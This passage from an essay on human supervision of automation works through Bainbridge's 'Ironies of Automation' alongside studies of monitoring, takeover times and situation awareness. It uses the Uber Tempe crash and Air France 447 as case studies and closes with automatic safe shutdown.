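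Requiring two alarms to agree looks best only because the calculation assumes that the alarms fail independently. The three gauge alarms at Buncefield failed together because they all relied on the same reading.

Bainbridge suggests "alarms on alarms" to check that the alarm system is working. She also warns that a mass of flashing red lights will confuse operators, so a large plant needs software to work out which alarms matter. Both additions are automation that can also fail, so step 3 of her argument still applies, though more layers must now fail before a fault causes harm.

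### Checking a machine that is usually right

The same arithmetic can be used to test step 6. Suppose a computer makes a wrong decision once in 1,000 times, and an operator correctly judges 99 percent of its right decisions and 99 percent of its wrong ones. When the operator objects, the computer is wrong only 9 percent of the time. If the operator overruled the computer at every objection, he would replace about ten good decisions for every bad one.

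This supports Bainbridge's worry about which decisions to accept, but it also suggests a remedy, which is that the operator's objection can trigger a second look instead of an override. If a second look takes a minute and a wrong decision destroys a batch of chemicals, it makes sense to check eleven decisions to find the bad one. The monitor's task becomes impossible only when there is no time for a second look or no better evidence to consult.

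Step 5 also holds for only some processes. Checking a result can be much easier than producing it. An operator cannot repeat the calculations behind each valve movement, but he can see whether the water is between the two lines on the tank. Bainbridge gives the batch process as a harder case. The correct temperature or pressure changes throughout the batch, so an operator has to know what it should be at each moment before he can see that it is wrong. When a decision's effects appear only weeks later, the operator may have nothing to check in time.

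The premise in step 4 is also not always true. Designers often install computers because they are cheaper or never get tired, and the computer may be worse than a person at part of the job. A driver with level 2 automation can usually detect a parked lorry as well as the car can, and sometimes better. In such cases the human monitor can judge the machine, and the main problem is staying attentive.

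### Displays, slower machines and a vibrating vest

Bainbridge considers several ways to make monitoring easier, including a display that shows the target next to the actual value, so that the operator can see a deviation without having to remember what is normal. But the operator will not watch this display if the computer hardly ever fails. A computer that can calculate the target values could also compare them with the actual ones and sound the alarm itself. Target values help most after something has alerted the operator, who then needs to find out what is wrong.

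Bainbridge argues that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the reasoning back to where it went wrong. Designing the computer this way makes checking possible, but the company loses some of the benefit it bought the computer for. Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

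She also wants automation to fail obviously. Engineers often praise people for getting worse gradually under strain instead of stopping all at once. This is a drawback in a machine, because the person monitoring it can easily miss a slow decline.

Another approach is to send warnings through a sense that the person is not already using. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest that vibrates to show where a hazard is. Each spot on the back stood for a direction around the vehicle, and for a drone, the front showed whether the hazard was above or below. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car and drone. In each trial, the vehicle ran by itself for about ten seconds, a sound announced a hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in. Participants had the camera views,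 the vest or both, and then reported the number, location and order of the hazards. They also rated their own situation awareness and workload.

| Vehicle | Awareness with cameras only | Awareness with vest only | Awareness with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

The score adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of how demanding the situation was. The vest raised this score without significantly changing workload. The drone was harder to monitor than the car, probably in part because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, compared with 8 positions on one level around the car.

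The analysis used people's ratings of their own awareness, not the accuracy of their reports, so it cannot show that the vest helped them locate hazards correctly. Wang and colleagues also announced every hazard with a sound after a few seconds, so they tested what SAE International calls receptivity. The vest may be a good way to show someone where to look, but the study gives no evidence about whether people would notice an unannounced failure.

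### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation reassigns tasks between the person and the computer while the system is running, based on the person's workload or performance. Bainbridge describes an early version by Chu and Rouse, in which a computer took over some decisions when tasks began to queue. The threshold was one other task waiting if the person was also steering by hand, and three if an autopilot was steering.

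Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that operators let the computer assign most tasks when they were not busy but overrode it more when they were busy, which is the opposite of what a designer would want. She also cites Enstrom and Rouse, who stressed that the operator has to know which tasks the computer is handling at any moment, because otherwise each may leave a task to the other.

Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy used the idea in 1996 to improve monitoring. Their volunteers again steered and managed fuel while the engine task was automated, this time in three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before returning it to automation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly made this switch. In the comparison groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

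All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. When the automation resumed after the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before. This is some of the best evidence for a practical remedy, because people got better at monitoring automation that had not changed. The experiment lasted an hour and a half, so it does not show how often someone would need a period of manual work during months of routine operation.

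Operators also cannot take manual control of some processes, even briefly. For example, some aircraft are too unstable for a person to fly. Where manual control is possible, operators may want it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the plant to manual.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Uber required her to watch the road with her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take control in an emergency.

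According to the NTSB, Uber intended the system to reach level 4, which would need no human monitoring. During development, however, it depended on constant human monitoring, as a level 2 system does. The table shows the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | The computer | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
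| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and then predicted that she would stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
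| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The computer tracked Herzberg throughout but kept failing to predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

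Uber had added the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms. Like any detector of rare events, a car that brakes hard at every apparent emergency may brake mostly when there is no real one. But the computer did not warn the operator when the delay began. It alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as an attentive person in a tracking experiment takes just to begin a correction.

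Uber switched off the Volvo test car's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever the car was driving itself. Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its system working and its sensors performing ideally. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

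Until about five months earlier, a second person had sat beside the driver and recorded unusual events. A new tablet made the recording simpler, so Uber gave both jobs to one operator and could put more cars on the road. A second person might have seen Herzberg or noticed that the driver was not looking.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. Vasquez, the operator, spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, once for 6.9 seconds. Her phone streamed a television programme for the whole trip.

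The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the computer driving. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency and found that Uber had not done enough to counter it. The company had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number was probably higher because the company checked so rarely.

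When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and limited the cars to 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at that speed.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board investigates causes and does not assign legal blame.

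Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide but decided not to charge Uber. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the programme played on another phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out alone, and that a crash would have happened eventually.

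The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The vigilance experiments do not excuse her, since people who lose concentration still notice much of what happens in front of them, and she broke a clear rule. But Uber had her do this job alone at night, on a route she had already covered dozens of times, and had cameras it could have used to check whether she was watching.

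## Taking control back when automation fails

After noticing a failure, the person taking over has to look at the process, understand what is wrong, decide what to do, act, and keep correcting until the process is stable. In Tempe, the Uber operator looked up about a second before impact, which left almost no time for the remaining steps.

### The time a takeover needs

At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a driver who needs 7 seconds to take over travels 210 metres in that time. The table breaks down those 7 seconds for a hypothetical driver who is reading when the car detects a stationary lorry ahead and sounds an alarm.

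| Step | What the driver does | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the alarm | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Look | Finds the lorry and checks the mirrors | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Understand | Realises that the lorry is not moving | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| Decide | Chooses to brake instead of changing lanes | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Act | Presses the brake | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Stabilise | Adjusts the braking and steering until the car is under control | 2.0 s | 60 m |

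The driver starts braking 5 seconds after the alarm, when the car has travelled 150 metres. Firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, takes another 75 metres to stop the car, so the alarm has to sound when the car is at least 225 metres from the lorry. If it sounds at 210 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 48 km/h.

Other processes allow much more time. If the water in a tank rises by half a centimetre a second, it takes more than three minutes to rise a metre, and the operator can spend most of that time working out why the level is rising.

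The steps can also overlap or happen out of order. A startled driver may brake before understanding what is ahead. This saves time if braking is the right response, but wastes time if the danger is a lorry close behind.

### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from the alarm, or from the event that required a response, to the driver's first intervention. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation of these condition averages was 1.45 seconds, which does not include differences among drivers within a condition.

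Much of the variation in takeover time came from how much time drivers had. In one experiment, people who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, people who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. In studies that compared a short deadline with a long one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had the long one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these drivers use the extra time to check the mirrors and adjust their position.

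Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to drivers' takeover time. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over, so experiments that repeat the test make people look quicker than they would be in a real failure.

A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025), partly contradicts the findings of Zhang and colleagues. Both found that drivers took longer to take over when they had more time, but Sekadakis and Yannis linked urgent requests to takeover times 36.7 percent longer, while Zhang and colleagues linked urgency to shorter ones. The contradiction may arise because studies define their terms inconsistently, a problem Sekadakis notes in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*. Sekadakis and Yannis also found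 that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering, more weaving in the lane and somewhat more crashes.

Designers cannot rely on the average time drivers need to take back control, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists one study in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, a car that allowed 4.33 seconds would give about four in ten of these drivers too little time. One in 100 would need more than 10 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels about 300 metres.

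Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds between the request to take over and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this is too short for many people, and the studies they list recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. Drivers make their first input after about 2.65 seconds, a delay researchers call takeover time. On average, the recommended times leave about 6 more seconds to bring the car under control, so takeover time is less than a third of the total.

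Recordings from real roads suggest why drivers need that margin. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 6,206 takeovers in cars with level 2 automation. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle in front when the automation switched off. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of these cases, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. The study does not show that the takeovers caused the danger, because the cars were already closing on the vehicle in front. But it shows that a driver can have control for a second or more before time to collision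 starts to rise.

Almost all the other evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The averages also leave out people who never responded, whom designers should worry about most.

### What the person may lack

Bainbridge explains why a person who was once good at controlling a process may be unable to take it over. The operator may be out of practice at manual control, or may not know the current state of the process or how it behaves outside routine operation.

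An experienced process operator can change a level or a temperature smoothly with only a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Without practice, people lose their sense of how strongly to correct and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring automation may control the process like a beginner. In the crossover model, an extra 0.2 seconds of delay can bring an aircraft close to a growing oscillation. The pilot in the worked example had a delay of 0.3 seconds and a phase margin of 38 degrees. If lack of practice increases the delay to 0.5 seconds and the pilot corrects as strongly as before, the margin falls to 4 degrees.

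An operator who is out of practice also finds it harder to diagnose the fault. If the level overshoots, the operator cannot easily tell whether the valve is faulty or they turned it too far. Bainbridge points out that something is usually wrong with the process when a person has to take over, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

The person may also lack a current picture of the process. People who control a plant by hand remember its latest readings, what they have already decided, and what they expect to happen next. For example, an operator may know that the tank level is a little high because a pump downstream is due to start in five minutes. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who has to take over from a computer within a minute has to make decisions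 without that picture.

The third is knowledge of how the process behaves when something unusual happens. Operators need it to work out a response when no procedure applies. Bainbridge argues that people develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and recall it easily only if they use it often, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge worried that automated plants were depending on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. If she was right, a company might see no harm for years after automating a plant and then find that nobody knew how to run it by hand. She did not estimate how fast skills fade, so a company cannot use her argument to decide how often its operators should practise.

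### Does partial automation keep people aware?

If people lose track of a process because a computer makes all the decisions, leaving some to them might help. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this idea by having volunteers make navigation decisions for a car journey. Some volunteers had no help. Others had an expert system, a program that applies rules to make recommendations. It either recommended a choice, acted if the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or made every decision alone. The program then failed, and everyone had to decide for themselves.

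People who had worked with full automation took longer to make a decision after the failure than people who had worked by hand all along. They also had poorer situation awareness, the knowledge of what a process is doing, what that means and what it will do next. They had seen the basic facts just as well, but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. The groups with partial automation lost less awareness than those with full automation.

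Endsley and Kiris concluded that people understood less because they took in information passively instead of using it to make decisions. This fits the results well, since the people with full automation had not missed the facts. Their conclusion also suggests that showing a supervisor more data will not help much if the supervisor has no reason to think about it. However, the task in the study was choosing a route, which is much simpler than running a power station, and choosing slowly does not make a car unstable.

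In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments. They found that as automation increased, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell, but their situation awareness got worse and they coped less well when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For example, a computer that decides which valve to open would be riskier in this respect than a display that warns of a high tank level.

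This is a trade-off between performance in normal operation and performance when the automation fails. Suppose that more automation saves a plant £1,000 a day but adds £500,000 to the cost of each failure. The automation saves money overall if failures happen less than once in 500 days. If each failure instead costs an extra £50 million, failures must happen less than once in 137 years. The experiments show the direction of the trade-off, but a designer also needs to know its size and the failure rate.

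Designers might be able to reduce this trade-off by helping operators maintain situation awareness. If people respond badly to failures mainly because they have lost track of the process, automation that keeps them informed and involved should do less harm when it fails.

### Do the results apply to experienced operators?

The engineer David Kaber reviewed the research on levels of automation and accepted that its results were inconsistent, but he still thought the levels were useful to designers and wanted researchers to develop more detailed versions. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that researchers should consider abandoning the approach. Only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis had used people other than students. The table shows the results of those four and of an experiment by Jamieson and Skraaning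 in which licensed nuclear operators worked with four levels of automated procedures.

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after returning to manual control | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their speciality | −0.82 | No result | 0 |
| Military personnel doing an imagined future task | 0 | No result | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
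| Airline pilots | 1 | No result | No result |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | No result | 1 |

In these rank correlations, 1 means the measure rose consistently as automation increased, −1 means it fell consistently, and 0 means no relationship. The pattern from the meta-analysis does not appear here. The nuclear operators' situation awareness even improved with more automation, and the effect was large.

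The nuclear result suggests that automation does not always make experts less aware. Automated procedures may have given the operators time to think about the rest of the plant. Bainbridge cites a study with a similar result, in which pilots planned further ahead during emergencies when the autopilot was flying. In bad weather, however, the autopilot dealt with the conditions and the pilots planned less.

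But the table contains very little evidence about what happens when automation fails. Only one of the five studies has a result for the return to manual control, and it found no relationship. One null result cannot show that experienced people are unaffected. Jamieson and Skraaning have therefore shown that student experiments are a weak basis for designing a nuclear control room, but they have not shown that experts take over well.

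They also doubt that more detailed levels would help. Several airlines first taught pilots a strict hierarchy of automation levels but later dropped it, because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions on and off in many combinations. This is a strong objection to giving a whole cockpit one level number, but a weaker objection to studying a single function, such as pitch control, that either the pilot or the computer can perform.

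### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes what happened next almost second by second.

Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, an alarm sounded, and the copilot in the right seat said that he had the controls. He responded within seconds, which was excellent by the standard of the driving studies. But he began to pull the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed.

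A continuous stall warning began at 2:10:51. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell at around 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at about 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

| Step | What the crew did |
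|---|---|
| Notice | Noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but not the false airspeed readings that had caused it |
| Look | The flying pilot concentrated on keeping the wings level. The other read out failure messages and did not see at first that the aircraft was climbing |
| Understand | Said after about 11 seconds that they had lost the airspeed readings, but did not connect this with the procedure for it, and never identified the stall |
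| Decide | Did not agree on a plan, and the flying pilot did not say what he was trying to do |
| Act | The flying pilot made large movements of the stick from side to side and pulled the nose up |
| Stabilise | Lost control of the flight path, and the aircraft left its safe range of flight in less than a minute |

The first fault made the left airspeed display wrong for only 29 seconds and the right one for about a minute at most. The computers were still helping to hold the pitch, so the aircraft would have stayed nearly level if the copilot had made only gentle corrections to keep the wings level. His first actions created most of the time pressure because they put the aircraft into a climb, and each second of climbing used up speed and made recovery harder.

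The crew lacked all the things Bainbridge describes. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the same stick movement has a different effect than at low altitude and the margin before a stall is small. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, so he had not seen the climb that caused the stall. The copilots could only tell him that they had lost control and tried everything.

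The pilots may also have misinterpreted the aircraft's shaking as it stalled. Their theoretical training had linked such shaking with both stalling and flying too fast, although on an A330 it happens only near a stall. The BEA thinks the flying pilot may have believed he was going too fast. He may also have relied on the common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which was no longer true once the computers had withdrawn stall protection.

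The cockpit displays made these problems worse. Several failure messages appeared, but none indicated that the airspeed readings were unreliable. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, kept disappearing and reappearing, and its bars at times showed that he should raise the nose.

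The stall warning itself became misleading, giving the pilot the opposite of the feedback he needed. The computers rejected the measurements that triggered it whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

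The accident should not be blamed on two unusually poor pilots. The BEA studied earlier cases in which airliners lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews also doubted the stall warning, and none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. But they kept their aircraft close to the intended flight path, so a surprised crew with little practice does not always lose control.

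The copilots had never practised flying by hand at that altitude, so the accident is not clear evidence that automation wears away skills people once had. It fits better with the warning that people who join an automated system late may never learn to control it manually.

### Practice and simulators

The most direct remedy is to let people control the process by hand. Bainbridge suggests doing this for a short period in each shift, and says the company must provide a simulator if that idea is laughable. Practice on the real process also keeps operators aware of its current state, which a simulator cannot do. But routine practice does not teach people how to handle unusual conditions. An airline pilot who lands by hand every week may still not know how the aircraft handles at 38,000 feet.

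A training simulator does not always have to be expensive. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and static pictures of a control panel are enough for faults that an operator can recognise from steady readings. If a fault shows only in how the readings change, the simulator has to reproduce those changes. Training operators to react quickly and accurately requires a simulator that closely matches the real equipment.

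No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching operators general ways of solving problems and training them on simulated faults that the instructor knows about but the trainee does not. She finds it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation.

Both Air France copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but no failure messages appeared in that exercise, so the real event looked different. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, knowing that the warning was coming. The BEA concludes that familiar exercises leave out the shock of a real failure, and that a simulator may never reproduce every way in which airspeed readings can fail. Practising varied, unannounced failures would prepare pilots better,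 but it takes more training time.

Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in and so get the least experience. Bainbridge calls this perhaps the final irony. A manager whose plant almost never fails may see that reliability as a reason to cut the training budget. Car drivers usually get no training for takeovers, because nobody requires it.

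### Earlier warnings and better displays

More warning gives the person time for every step, but the automation can give it only if it detects the trouble early enough.

A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm. They suggest that the car should predict how long the driver needs and add a margin, so that someone reading gets more time than someone watching the road. This is sensible, but the car has to make an accurate prediction before it makes the request, and cameras that judge a driver's attention can still have trouble with poor light or a blocked view.

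Some failures give no useful warning. On Air France 447, the first disturbance in the airspeed readings came only about a second before the autopilot disconnected. Even then, a better display can save time by helping the person understand the problem. A message that the airspeed was unreliable would have pointed the crew to the right procedure. The BEA also suggests a visual stall warning and a display of how close the aircraft is to its limits.

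In a driving simulator, Sekadakis compared a basic display with one that combined pictures, sounds and vibration. With the richer display, drivers noticed the request to take over sooner but took longer to do so, and they had fewer close encounters with other vehicles. The richer display seems to have given them more time to look and think. A designer who measured only takeover time would have judged it a failure.

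A fault can disable displays, unlike training. An operator who has learned to run a plant from computer screens may be helpless if the screens go blank. Bainbridge supports wiring the most important gauges directly to the plant and using computer displays for the details. She also wonders whether a display that is too easy to read could leave operators knowing less about the process, because people remember information better when they have had to think about it.

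### Automatic safe shutdown

A machine that can make itself safe does not need a person to take over quickly. How much it should do alone depends on how fast failures develop and what stopping costs. Bainbridge recommends the following:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | The machine shuts itself down |
| The process can be left for several minutes | A person can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand |
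| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | A person buys time with responses practised until they are automatic, and the machine does whatever the person has no time for |
| The failure develops within a few seconds and without warning | The machine must respond reliably by itself, whatever that costs |

In the last case, even an operator who knew the exact state of the process would act too late, because nothing beforehand could have warned them. Her rule is therefore that nobody should build a plant whose failure would be unacceptable unless this automatic response is reliable.

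Stopping is not always safe. A chemical plant can often cut off its feed and cool down, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each process and make sure the machine can reach it after a failure. For a car, this may be the hard shoulder, which it can reach only if its steering and some of its sensors still work.

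For an aircraft, the equivalent is to keep flying steadily while the pilots work out what is wrong. The Air France autopilot instead handed over control when the displays were least reliable. A system that kept the wings level and held the last suitable pitch and thrust for a minute might have prevented the accident, because the airspeed readings returned within about that time. It would have needed to work without airspeed data, and it could have done harm if the aircraft had already been climbing too steeply or flying too slowly.

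Automatic shutdown also has to detect the failure, and it can cause losses by acting when nothing is wrong. If a plant loses £200,000 every time it shuts down, its managers will be tempted to raise the threshold for shutdown or switch the automatic system off. At Chernobyl, the operators had disconnected the circuits that would have shut down the reactor earlier.

The hardest part of the rule to meet is the requirement that the automatic response be "reliable". Engineers can test the response against failures they have thought of, but the usual reason for keeping an operator is to deal with the others. If one of those others could develop within seconds and cause a disaster, the operator could not prevent it, and the owner could not cite the operator's presence to justify building the plant.
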